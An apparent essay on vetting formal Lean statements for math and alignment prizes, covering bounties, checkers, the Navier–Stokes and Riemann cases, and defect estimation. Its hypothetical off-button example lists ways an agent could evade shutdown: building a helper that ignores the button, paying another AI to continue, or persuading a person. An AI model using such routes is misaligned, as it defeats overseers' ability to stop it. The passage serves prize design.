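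On Proofgold, a blockchain for formal mathematics, users can offer money for a proof of a conjecture or its negation. By early 2025, they had placed more than 13,000 bounties and collected almost 3,000. Proofgold's *Reward Bounty Propositions* explains that, for the first 5,000 blocks, half of each block's reward became a bounty on a pseudorandomly generated statement. Because nobody intended these statements to express a particular problem, they could not be misformalizations.

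The Foundation's Proximity Prize, worth $1 million according to the podcast Zero Knowledge, is closer to a formal prize for an open problem. It asked for proofs or disproofs of certain conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes, a way of adding redundancy to data that many cryptographic proof systems rely on. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) later reviewed the problems relevant to the prize. According to Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement*, new results appeared within days of the announcement, including counterexamples for particular ranges of the parameters. These early counterexamples were legitimate answers rather than exploits, but they suggest that outsiders can quickly find where a conjecture fails once money is at stake. An organiser would rather learn of such failures while the parameters can still change.

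In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation formalized a related problem in Lean and invited people to improve a proven security bound with the help of AI agents. Its announcement, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), says that entrants cannot change the theorem statement and that software checks each submission against it. The announcement mentions no reward for showing that the statement is wrong.

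### Junk reports and disputes over intent

AI tools make it easy to submit plausible nonsense. Wang and colleagues note that a wave of "slop" reports in 2025 greatly increased the workload of people reviewing software flaws, sometimes to a critical degree. Even honest participants create some extra work. For example, 15 percent of submissions from the winner of Sherlock's 2025 award for accuracy were invalid.

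A misformalization bounty has a better filter than most software bounty programmes, because Lean can check the evidence before anyone reads the report and the organiser can automatically return files that fail. There is no reason to exclude AI systems that submit working exploits, since that is what the bounty asks for. Some useless reports will still pass, such as a proof that the statement allows an odd case the posers don't mind. Requiring finders to quote the sentence that the case violates should remove many of these. The organiser could also limit each participant to two open reports until the posers accept one.

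Some disputes will remain because the statement of intent can be ambiguous too. Suppose a finder reports the agent whose care in building obedient subagents makes a button press less likely. The posers had written only that the agent must not interfere with the button, and they disagree about whether this counts as interference. The organiser should pay at least a reduced reward, because the finder has revealed a question that the posers need to answer before the announcement. If the posers decide that the agent should be able to win, the organiser publishes that decision and can't later refuse an entrant for relying on it.

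An organiser who rejects a report should publish the reasons. Other finders can then judge whether the process is fair, and that judgment affects how much they expect to be paid for reporting.

### When nobody reports a defect

If a bounty ends without a valid report, the statement may be sound. It is also possible that few people looked, that they looked in the wrong places, or that someone found a flaw and is withholding it to claim the main prize.

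A bounty can leave many errors behind, as the one on Humanity's Last Exam did. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says that the company removed every error correctly reported through the bounty programme and settled on a final set of 2,500 questions in April 2025. FutureHouse later estimated that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Scale AI's own check put the figure at 18 percent. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) still described concerns about ambiguous questions. The bounty's participants had thousands of questions to cover, and a single statement should get much closer attention.

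Companies with more at stake also don't assume their software is free of flaws because nobody has reported any. Fortune (2024) reports that Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, had nine independent audits of its new software and ran a $2.35 million contest with 500 researchers. Uniswap said the contest found no severe flaws, then offered up to $15.5 million to anyone who could find one.

One remedy is to plant an error in the formal statement. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes adding artificial flaws to software to give people more reason to search for the real ones. In the paper's model, a single planted flaw is enough, and the benefit is particularly large when the bounty budget is too small. For a prize, a planted flaw would also show whether anyone had read the file carefully. If nobody reports it, the absence of other reports is very weak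 evidence that the statement is correct.

The organiser should warn participants in the rules that the draft may contain a planted defect, and promise the normal reward for finding it. The organiser can describe the defect in a sealed file and publish the file's hash at the start. Opening the file when the window closes proves that the error was deliberate. The organiser then restores the clean text the posers had already signed. The planted defect should be about as subtle as the errors the organiser is worried about, because participants who find a missing "greater than 1" might still miss a bad definition of an overseer.

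## Fixing the text, the checker and the rules for late defects

Once the bounty has closed and the posers have signed the last repair, the organiser can publish the frozen statement, which is the exact text, definitions and software versions used to decide the prize. A mistake found after that can cost somebody money, so the announcement also needs rules for late defects.

### What to freeze

The theorem may take up only a few lines, but its meaning depends on thousands of others. The organiser should publish one archive containing:

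- the Lean file, with every helper definition and `sorry` in place of the proof;
- the exact versions of Lean, Mathlib and any other library;
- the axioms that a proof may use;
- the checker, its settings, and its limits on time and memory;
- the posers' statement of intent, the list of formalization choices and the test cases with their verdicts;
- the rules for late defects.

Lean projects record the version of Lean in one file and the exact commit of each library in another. The archive needs both files, because a Mathlib update can change what the statement means. If the announcement includes the archive's hash, anyone can later confirm that the archive is unchanged.

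Axioms are claims that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary work in Mathlib needs only three, including the axiom of choice. If the rules don't fix a list of allowed axioms, an entrant could add one that asserts the prize theorem. Allowing only the standard three also rules out `sorry`, which Lean records as an axiom, and `native_decide`, a command that relies on Lean's large compiler as well as its small kernel. An organiser who wants to allow `native_decide` for long computations should announce that at the start.

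Freezing the software causes trouble if someone finds a bug in it. An organiser who had promised to pay for any proof an older kernel accepts could have owed money for a fake one that exploited the bug fixed in Lean 4.32.2. The rules should therefore keep the statement fixed but require a winning proof to also pass the patched kernel, and preferably a second kernel by other developers.

If a prize stays open for ten years, entrants would also end up having to work with a ten-year-old library. The organiser could publish an updated edition of the statement every year or so, after rerunning the test cases and the automated provers, and still accept proofs of the original.

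If the prize pays for disproofs, the archive needs a second theorem that puts "not" in front of the entire first one. If an organiser writes the opposite claim by hand instead, the two statements may not be opposites, as happened with the Navier–Stokes prize.

### What Comparator checks

For the strictest level of checking, The Lean Language Reference recommends a program called Comparator. The organiser supplies a challenge file containing the frozen statement, and the entrant supplies a solution file with a proof of a theorem of the same name. Comparator then works through these steps:

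1. It compiles the entrant's file in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because compiling a Lean file can run any code the entrant has put there.
2. It exports the results to a plain format that contains only definitions, statements and proofs.
3. It compares the entrant's theorem with the organiser's, including every definition that the statement depends on.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
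5. It replays the exported proof through the kernel.

The third step stops an entrant from changing the question. In the covering problem, someone could write a solution file in which "covering system" means any non-empty list of residue classes. The theorem would look the same, but Comparator would reject the file because the definition had changed. Entrants can still add their own definitions and lemmas, provided the frozen statement doesn't depend on them.

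An organiser who uses Comparator still has to trust the kernel, the export program, the sandbox and Comparator itself. Running a second kernel reduces the risk of relying on the first. The organiser also has to trust the challenge file. If that file omits "greater than 1", Comparator will accept a proof of the faulty statement.

### Two statements that existed before the proofs

The value of fixing a statement early became clear in 2026, when people announced answers to two famous problems that already had Lean statements.

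The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of n numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches small volumes. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

When a counterexample was announced in 2026, the Formal Conjectures library already had a statement of the conjecture, so reviewers only had to confirm that the new proof was about that statement. A statement written in a hurry after the announcement could easily have failed to specify the kind of numbers involved. Anyone could then have "disproved" it using arithmetic modulo 3, where 3 counts as 0. In that arithmetic, the polynomial x − x³ has constant derivative 1 − 3x² = 1, but it has no inverse because it sends 0, 1 and 2 all to 0.

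The Riemann hypothesis was a harder test because the proof was so long. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and he had not published a conventional paper. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

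They could do this in a day because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's, and that separate proof checkers then validated the exported proof. Nobody had to search 17 million lines for a doctored definition of the zeta function, the function the hypothesis is about.

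Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis also handles a detail that a rushed formalizer might miss. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return something for every input. Mathlib therefore assigns an arbitrary value there, and the statement excludes that point.

The certificate covered only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed to have proved a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and a match with the classical statement can't show that the broader one is stated correctly. An alignment prize would have less protection than the classical hypothesis had, because few people will have used its definitions before the announcement. The checks described so far have to make up for that.

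A proof can also be certified without anyone understanding it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that day's three results by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann result last. A sponsor who wants an explanation as well as a verdict has to ask for one in the rules, for example by withholding a fifth of the prize money until the winner publishes a readable account.

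### The Navier–Stokes prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Navier–Stokes problem is carefully stated in ordinary mathematical language rather than Lean, but it is still the best example of a prize whose exact wording allowed an answer that many experts considered beside the point.

The equations describe a fluid that nobody can compress:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

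Here u is the velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity or internal friction, and f is a force from outside. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Fefferman's official text dates from 2000. In Clay's current copy, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), an entrant can win by proving any one of four statements:

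| | Fluid filling all of space | Fluid whose motion repeats in space |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth start leads to a smooth solution for all time | A | B |
| For some smooth start and some smooth outside force, no such solution exists | C | D |

Fefferman explained that the four alternatives were meant to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". He did not separately explain the role of the force, but it makes each side's task easier. Someone trying to prove that fluids stay smooth can assume there is no force, and someone trying to prove that they break down can choose a force that helps.

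This arrangement leaves a gap, because A and C could both be true. Fluids might always stay smooth with no force applied but break down under a carefully chosen one, so someone could win by proving C without answering the question in A. At least one of the two statements must be true, because if A is false, a fluid can break down with no force, and C allows the force to be zero. This rules out the possibility that the prize was impossible to win because both statements were false.

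The conditions on the force rule out trivial solutions. As OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* points out, anyone can write down an incompressible flow, calculate what is left over in the equation and call that the outside force, so that the equation holds automatically. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while that force stays smooth. Fefferman also required the force to fade at great distances and late times. Steady gravity doesn't meet this requirement, even though gravity is his example of an outside force.

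### OpenAI's claim and the unforced question

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. In its construction, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion. A spinning column forms, and its speed grows without limit as it shrinks. With time τ left before the blowup, the column's radius is proportional to √τ, while its typical speed grows slightly faster than 1/√τ. The column's volume shrinks so quickly that its energy tends to zero. Ripples in a ring around the column cancel the part of the leftover force that would otherwise become infinite.

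OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes giving A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others, so OpenAI had not singled out the forced versions from the start. A prize with several alternatives is only as hard as the easiest one, because an entrant with enough computing power can try them all at once.

The agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and another AI model took 17 more to formalize it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The company spent more than the prize money and said it did not intend to claim the prize. An organiser who assumes that nobody will spend more than the prize money attacking a statement could badly underestimate the effort.

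Lei and Ren, two mathematicians outside OpenAI, have since rewritten the argument for human readers. They present the second half in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) and claim no original mathematics.

Many specialists accepted the proof but thought it answered the wrong question. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the most important problem was still unsolved. Most researchers had been looking for a fluid that blows up through its own motion. Howlett reports that nine days after OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't work without the external force.

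Others defended the use of an external force. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the forced approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, told Howlett that some kind of external force acts on every fluid we know of. Fefferman, who chose the alternatives, was also pleased with the result, so C was at most a poor choice for people who cared only about A.

A one-sentence public explanation of intent could have avoided much of this argument, for example, "We would welcome a breakdown under an artificial force, even if it tells us nothing about a fluid left alone." Specialists who disagreed could have said so in 2000, and the Institute could have offered a separate prize for each question.

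Later, on November 20, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. Hindustan Times reported that they had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, and that nobody outside the team had checked the result. If the result is correct for a fluid filling all of space, it disproves A and proves C with the force set to zero, which should satisfy both camps. On the same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction and are not part of the prize. Tao notes that they had formalized that proof in Lean.

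### A missing condition on the pressure

The official text also had a defect. In B and D the fluid's motion repeats in space, but the original conditions required only the velocity to repeat, not the pressure.

Suppose the whole fluid moves in one direction at speed g(t), and the pressure is −g′(t)x, where x is the distance in that direction. The pressure changes at a constant rate along x, so it pushes every part of the fluid equally and the velocity still repeats across space. If g(t) = t/(1 − t), the fluid starts at rest and its speed grows without limit as t approaches 1, without any outside force.

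This example does not solve D, which requires that no smooth solution exist, because a fluid that stays at rest is a smooth solution with the same starting state. But the example shows that one starting state can lead to many different motions, which is not what anyone studying these fluids has in mind.

*Localisation and Compactness Properties of the Navier–Stokes Global Regularity Problem* (Tao, 2013) calls the lack of a requirement that the pressure repeat a "technical loophole". Without that requirement, someone can set the fluid moving in a way that removes the influence of the outside force. Tao proved that, under this wording, smooth solutions exist for every repeating force if they exist with no force. As originally worded, D could therefore be true only if B was false.

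Leaving out a condition on the pressure made the prize harder to win, because anyone proving D has to rule out every solution and the omission allowed more of them. They would have needed to show that an unforced fluid can break down, so the faulty version for repeating fluids amounted to the question many specialists preferred. Tao proposed a correction that specifies the pressure in a standard way.

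Jorma Jormakka had already tried to use the gap. In 2010 he published a paper on repeating fluids with a pressure that did not repeat, and presented it as meeting the official definition. That August, an editor on Wikipedia's *Talk:Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness* wrote that the paper, by its author's own admission, exploited a defect in how the official problem defines external forces. A discussion page is weak evidence of what he proved. But by Tao's later theorem, a valid proof of D as then worded would have shown that an unforced fluid can break down, a question that remained open.

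Clay's copy of the text now ends with an undated list of errata, which adds the requirement that the pressure be periodic in space. OpenAI's claim to D depends on this correction because its forced construction does not show a breakdown without a force. Its claim to C doesn't depend on it, since C concerns a fluid that fills all of space.

The correction itself cites the wrong equation. It adds the condition to equation (8), which describes the starting velocity and the force, but the requirement that a solution must repeat is in equation (10). A second correction gives a new version of "equation (10)" that is clearly meant for equation (12). Both numbers are too low by two, perhaps because they refer to another edition. Following them literally would leave the solution's pressure unconstrained and delete the requirement that its velocity repeat. A mathematician can see what Fefferman meant,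 but a formalizer working from the literal text might not. An organiser who corrects a prize statement should publish the whole new text with a date and version number, and list the changes separately.

### How Clay decides

Clay does not promise to pay for a proof of the official text. Under Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, dated September 26, 2018, a solution has to meet four conditions:

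- A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal, has published it.
- At least two years have passed since then.
- Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
- It satisfactorily answers the questions in the official description.

Clay judges the last two at its sole discretion. It may also change or interpret the rules. Its decisions are final, and it doesn't have to explain them to the people whose work it evaluates. It keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years unless its boards agree otherwise. Nobody can submit a solution to Clay directly, so OpenAI's intention not to claim the prize may matter less than it seems. Under these rules, Clay could not have paid before September 2028 even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement.

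The rules do provide for one kind of late defect. If someone finds a counterexample that shows a problem needs rewording or the removal of a special case, Clay may keep the main prize open and pay that person a small prize from separate funds, in an amount it chooses at the time. This does not apply to the Navier–Stokes problem or to P versus NP, a question about the limits of computation, for which Clay evaluates "a resolution in either direction" in the normal way. That wording suits a question with two opposite answers better than the Navier–Stokes statements A and C, which could both be true.

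Clay's public statements have left its decision open. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on September 11, described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". It did not mention the outside force. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, acknowledged that its rules dated from a time when formal verification was much less developed. It defended the principles behind those rules, which are that a proof must be correct and must also gain the broad acceptance that comes from understanding it.

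### Three policies for a late defect

Suppose a checker accepts a proof of a frozen alignment statement, but the posers say the proof doesn't answer their question. The organiser can pay the full prize anyway, pay a smaller sum and repair the statement, or let a jury decide. The choice has to be in the rules from the first day.

| Policy | Entrants' trust | Organiser's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pay as written | High, because the checker alone decides | Losing the whole prize to an unintended solution |
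| Pay a smaller sum and repair | Fairly high if the rules define a defect narrowly | A small payment, a delay and possibly a dispute |
| Leave it to a jury | Depends on the jurors and their record | Little money, but fewer entrants and arguments over the verdict |

**Pay as written.** Under this policy, the sponsor keeps the promise that makes a formal prize attractive. An entrant can spend a year on the problem knowing that nobody's opinion will affect the outcome. If the problem statement for a $1 million prize has a 5 percent chance of containing an exploitable defect, the expected loss is $50,000, which the sponsor may be willing to accept.

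Paying as written also requires a larger bounty before the announcement. The policy works best for small prizes and for well-studied statements like the Riemann hypothesis.

The sponsor can **pay a smaller sum and repair the statement**. The closest precedent is Clay's small prize for a counterexample that leads to a rewording, but entrants can't know the amount in advance. The rules for an alignment prize should state the amount and set it no higher than the bounty offered before the announcement, so that nobody gains by saving a defect for later. With an award of $50,000 and the same 5 percent chance of a defect, the expected cost falls to $2,500, and the main prize stays open.

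If entrants expect the organiser to call a real solution an exploit one time in ten, a correct proof is worth $905,000 to them on average instead of $1 million. A procedure like this would limit the organiser's freedom, though nobody appears to have tried it:

1. Within 30 days of the checker accepting a proof, the organiser must either pay or quote the sentence in the signed statement of intent that the solution violates.
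2. The posers publish a repaired statement that changes as little as possible.
3. The entrant has 60 days to adapt the proof. If the checker accepts it as a proof of the repaired statement, the entrant wins the full prize.
4. Otherwise the entrant receives the smaller award, and the prize reopens with the repaired statement.

An arbitrator with no stake in the prize decides only whether the quoted sentence supports the objection and whether the repair goes further than that sentence requires. This leaves most of the decision to the checker. In the covering problem with "greater than 1" missing, a submission with a real odd covering system would satisfy the repaired statement without important changes, but a submission of 0 mod 1 would not.

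Under these rules, a sponsor using Fefferman's text would have had to pay in full for a valid proof of C. Fefferman explicitly allowed a smooth force, so the sponsor could not have cited anything in the text to reject a proof that used one. If specialists were disappointed by such a proof, the sponsor would have had a reason to offer another prize for A.

Statements that turn out to be impossible, or harder than the posers meant, as D was, need a different rule. Anyone who demonstrates such a defect receives the smaller award, and the organiser publishes an easier version. A proof of the old version should still win, because it proves at least as much as the new version requires. For example, a proof of D with the pressure left free would also prove the corrected D.

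**A jury could rule on late defects.** It could recognise a defect that nobody foresaw and reward an unexpected solution that the statement of intent seems to exclude. Clay can ask entrants to accept its sole discretion because mathematicians watch its decisions and its prizes bring fame as well as money. A new alignment prize has no such record, so entrants would have to guess how its jurors would judge a proof that nobody has seen yet.

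An organiser who chooses a jury should name the jurors at the start, publish their reasons, and require them to award the prize unless a large majority finds a conflict with the statement of intent. The organiser should also advertise the contest as a judged prize, because entrants who have read that a program decides the winner will feel cheated if a panel overrules it.

Whichever policy the organiser chooses, a short delay between acceptance and payment is useful. Clay's two-year wait would be too long for a prize decided by machine, but 90 days would give outsiders time to read the proof and test it with other kernels. The rules should list every reason the organiser may refuse payment after the delay, such as a bug in the checker, a breach of the entry rules or a defect under the published policy. Otherwise the organiser would have as much discretion as a jury.

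## Deciding whether the statement is ready

After the checks, the organiser knows which defects people found and has to judge how many they missed. Software engineers face the same problem after several people review a design document. Some estimate the number of missed defects with a method biologists use to count wild animals.

### Estimating how many defects remain

A biologist catches and marks some deer, releases them, and later catches a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first group was probably about half of the population. In the software version, called capture–recapture estimation, two inspectors read the same document separately, and a defect that both find is like a marked deer caught again.

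Suppose two reviewers of a Lean file find 8 and 6 defects, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 8, which suggests a success rate of about half. If the second reviewer's 6 defects are half of the total, there are 12. The general formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, is

N = n₁n₂/m = (8 × 6)/4 = 12,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and m is the number they both found. Together they know of 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 defects, so about 2 remain. Chapman's version, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives (9 × 7)/5 − 1 = 11.6.

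The estimate changes a lot if the reviewers have one more or one fewer defect in common. With 3 in common, the simple estimate is 16 defects in total, and the reviewers have found 11 of them. With 5 in common, the estimate is 9.6, and they have found 9. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) prefer a range to a single number for this kind of estimate in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*.

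The formula works well only if the reviewers find defects independently and every defect is equally easy to find. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated pairs of inspectors reading a document with 30 defects, running 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. Chapman's version was the best of the six methods they compared, but it underestimated the number of defects when the inspectors found few of the same defects or when some defects were much harder to find than others.

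In one of these combinations, each inspector had a 72 percent chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and an 8 percent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Together they found about 12 on average. The median estimate of the total was 14, which suggests that 2 defects were left, but about 18 were. A company that used Chapman's estimate to order a second inspection whenever the first had found less than 57 percent of the defects would have made the right decision in only 2 percent of the runs. In most of the 48 combinations, using the estimate still led to better decisions than never inspecting again, though those decisions were often right less than 70 percent of the time.

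Tests on real documents also produced low estimates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections in which software professionals at NASA checked requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. It found no method satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. An earlier analysis of the same inspections, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues), put the median error of the better methods at 5 to 16 percent with four or more inspectors. It recommended the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) found that most evaluations favoured the jackknife, but that there was too little experience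 of using these methods in practice.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low because the defects they hide don't affect the reviewers' counts. Suppose both reviewers learned the problem from the same flawed paper and so can't recognise three further defects in the Lean file. They still find 8 and 6 defects with 4 in common, so the estimate is still 12, but the file has 15.

An older method, which Harlan Mills proposed in 1972, is to plant defects and see how many the reviewers find. If they find 3 of 4 planted defects and 6 real ones, the estimate is 8 real defects in total. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, which would again make the estimate too low.

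Capture–recapture is also least informative at the end of the vetting. If both reviewers find nothing, the simple formula divides 0 by 0, and Chapman's version gives 0 however many flaws the file contains. An organiser can therefore treat a high estimate, or two lists with little overlap, as a reason for another round, but shouldn't treat a low estimate as a reason to stop.

The same method could use bounty reports. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* describes a tool that treats successive batches of reports from a crowd of testers as captures. For a prize, duplicate reports would be useful only if they arrive before the organiser publishes the defect, because people stop reporting a defect once it's public.

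### What another round is worth

Suppose a statement has a 3 percent chance of leading the sponsor to pay a $1,000,000 prize for an unintended solution. The expected payment is $30,000. A further round of checks that halves the chance saves $15,000 on average, so if the round costs $15,000, it breaks even on money alone. In general, a round is worth paying for when

(p − p′) × L > c,

where p and p′ are the chances of the loss before and after the round, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of the round.

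A second round would save only $7,500 if it also halved the chance, from 1.5 to 0.75 percent. It would probably do less, because the remaining defects are the ones that earlier reviewers missed. Halving is a reasonable guess for a first careful reading, since El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a literature review in which inspections found 57 percent of defects on average.

The 3 percent figure is harder to justify. It matches the share of too-weak statements in the audit of the Formal Conjectures library, but nobody has a comparable figure for alignment, so an organiser should repeat the calculation with other values. At 10 percent, the same $15,000 round saves $50,000, and at 1 percent it saves $5,000. The expected loss is also smaller if the rules pay only a reduced award for a late defect.

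A flawed statement can waste researchers' time as well as prize money. Four of the 100 audited statements were unprovable. A prize for such a statement never pays out, so counting only payments would leave out the wasted work. If ten researchers each spend half a year on it, and a year of each researcher's time is worth $100,000, they lose $500,000 worth of work. A sponsor that pays for a trick may also attract fewer entrants to its next prize. But another round of vetting delays the announcement, which may delay the answer.

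The table puts invented figures on these effects. It assumes that the round takes six weeks and halves every risk:

| Effect of the round | Assumption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Less chance of paying for an unintended solution | 3% chance of losing $1,000,000 | +$15,000 |
| Less chance of an impossible prize | 4% chance of wasting $500,000 of work | +$10,000 |
| Less chance of damage to the sponsor's credibility | 3% chance of losing $500,000 | +$7,500 |
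| Delay | 30% chance that the prize works; an answer one year sooner is worth $200,000 | −$7,000 |
| Cost of the round | | −$15,000 |
| Total | | +$10,500 |

The round that broke even when counting prize money alone is now worth $10,500. The table still omits the cost of misdirected research. Other teams may build on a theorem that doesn't mean what they think, or a developer may rely on it in deployment decisions. For an alignment prize, this could be the largest cost, and there is no good way to estimate it.

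Briand and colleagues note that underestimating the remaining defects may do much more harm than overestimating them. For this prize, an unnecessary round wastes $15,000 and six weeks, while a missed exploit can cost $1,000,000. When the figures are close, the organiser should run the round.

### When to stop

The organiser should write down the stopping rules before the first review, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to skip the last check. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of respondents had never inspected anything a second time. At AT&T, teams sometimes skipped second inspections that their own data supported.

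A statement is ready to announce when all of these are true of the same version of the text:

- No poser has an unresolved objection.
- Every test case gets the verdict the posers agreed on, including the cases hidden from the formalizers.
- Someone has explained every difference between the independent formalizations, with either an equivalence proof or a case on which the posers have ruled.
- A full bounty window has passed without a valid report since the last change.

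The statement isn't ready until every objection is resolved and people can explain any proof or disproof the automated provers found in their last run. An objection is resolved when the organiser changes the text to meet it or the poser withdraws it in writing; the other posers can't outvote it.

None of these rules sets an acceptable number of defects. Briand and colleagues warn that inspectors given such a limit are tempted to report only as many defects as it allows, so that the document passes.

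Small prizes don't justify all of this. For a $5,000 prize, a 3 percent chance of paying for an unintended solution costs $150 on average. The organiser could skip the bounty, keep the first three rules and tell entrants which checks the statement has had.

### Which changes require starting again

A late correction doesn't always mean repeating months of work:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
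| A comment or the name of a definition | Confirm that the statement is otherwise identical, and ask the posers to sign the new version |
| A different definition with a proof that it is equivalent to the old one | Test cases and provers |
| A new version of Lean or Mathlib | Test cases and provers, plus a comparison of every library definition the statement uses |
| A condition, a quantifier or the meaning of a definition | All the checks, including a full bounty window |
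| The posers' statement of intent | All the checks, with new formalizers |
| A larger prize | The bounty, at a higher reward, and the provers, with a larger budget |

The last two rows are easy to overlook. Formalizers who have compared their drafts can't give an independent reading of a new statement of intent. A larger prize also makes it more profitable to keep an exploit secret, so the old bounty may no longer be enough to get people to report one.

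An organiser should treat replacing one definition with another as a change of meaning, even if it looks like tidying up, unless someone has proved in Lean that the two are equivalent. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives the example of a benchmark that needed the term "perfect set". Its first version spelled out the meaning because Mathlib had no such definition at the time, and a later version used the one Mathlib had since added. Mathematicians treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean their equivalence needs a proof.

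### When to refuse

Some problems aren't ready for a formal prize, however much the sponsor spends on checks. The clearest sign is that the posers can't agree on concrete cases. For example, one may want to reward an agent that gets itself switched off because it's about to cause a catastrophe, while another counts any attempt to cause a shutdown as a failure. They could still write separate formal statements if each poser's own verdicts are consistent; otherwise, no formal statement can match what they mean. An organiser can check for consistency by asking each poser about the same cases again two weeks later, in a different order.

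The other sign is that every repair opens another unintended solution. Several repairs don't prove that a problem is hopeless, since Erdős problem 978 took several attempts and ended up with a better wording. But repairs to the off-button example could keep failing. If the statement only bans blocking the button, the agent can build a helper that ignores it. If the formalizer extends the shutdown requirement to everything the agent has built, the agent can pay an existing AI system to continue. If the formalizer covers paid systems too, the agent can persuade a person to do the work. By then the posers need a general account of when the agent's work has stopped, rather than another exception.

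Once three exploits depend on the same term, the organiser should stop repairing the statement and return the term to the posers as a research question. The limit of three is a suggestion, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Refusing to announce the prize has to be a realistic option. The sponsor should agree at the start to pay the organiser and the reviewers the same amount whether or not the prize goes ahead. If it doesn't, the organiser can publish the failed drafts and the exploits, which may help whoever tries next.

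### Narrower, mixed and judged prizes

A sponsor can still pay for work on a problem that fails these tests. The best form of prize depends on what the people posing the problem do agree on.

If they agree on part of the problem, the sponsor can offer a prize for **a narrower lemma**. Adamczewski explains that conjectures about integer sequences are relatively unlikely to be misformalized because they involve only integers and elementary operations. Most statements about agents depend on far more definitions, but a sponsor could limit the shutdown problem to agents with a fixed, finite list of actions. A computer could then check many small cases completely, as in the off-button example. However, the lemma may turn out not to matter. ARC's matrix questions, for instance, came from a larger plan that ARC revised after the contest. The sponsor should set the prize at what the lemma would be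 worth if the larger problem stayed unsolved.

If the posers agree on the cases but can't find a definition that fits them all, **a formal check followed by a jury** works better. Entrants write their own definitions and theorem, Lean checks the proof, and the jury decides whether the theorem answers the question. The jury only has to read the definitions and the statement, which may take a few pages even when the proof takes thousands of lines. In Google DeepMind's test on the Erdős problems, a formal check could have removed the 137 wrong answers and left the mathematicians only 63 to read.

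This arrangement delays vetting until entries arrive, and entrants have a reason to choose definitions that make their theorems easy to prove. The organiser should publish most of the agreed test cases and require every entry to handle them correctly. The jury can keep a few cases hidden, with their hash published in advance, and should run automated provers on each entrant's definitions before awarding any money.

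If the posers can't agree even on the cases, the only option left is **a fully judged prize**. It can reward a partial idea or a useful definition, as earlier alignment contests did, but someone has to read every entry, and the result depends on the judges. Judges chosen from the posers will probably disagree about the same cases, so the organiser should publish each judge's verdicts on the disputed cases before the contest opens. Entrants will then know whom they have to convince.
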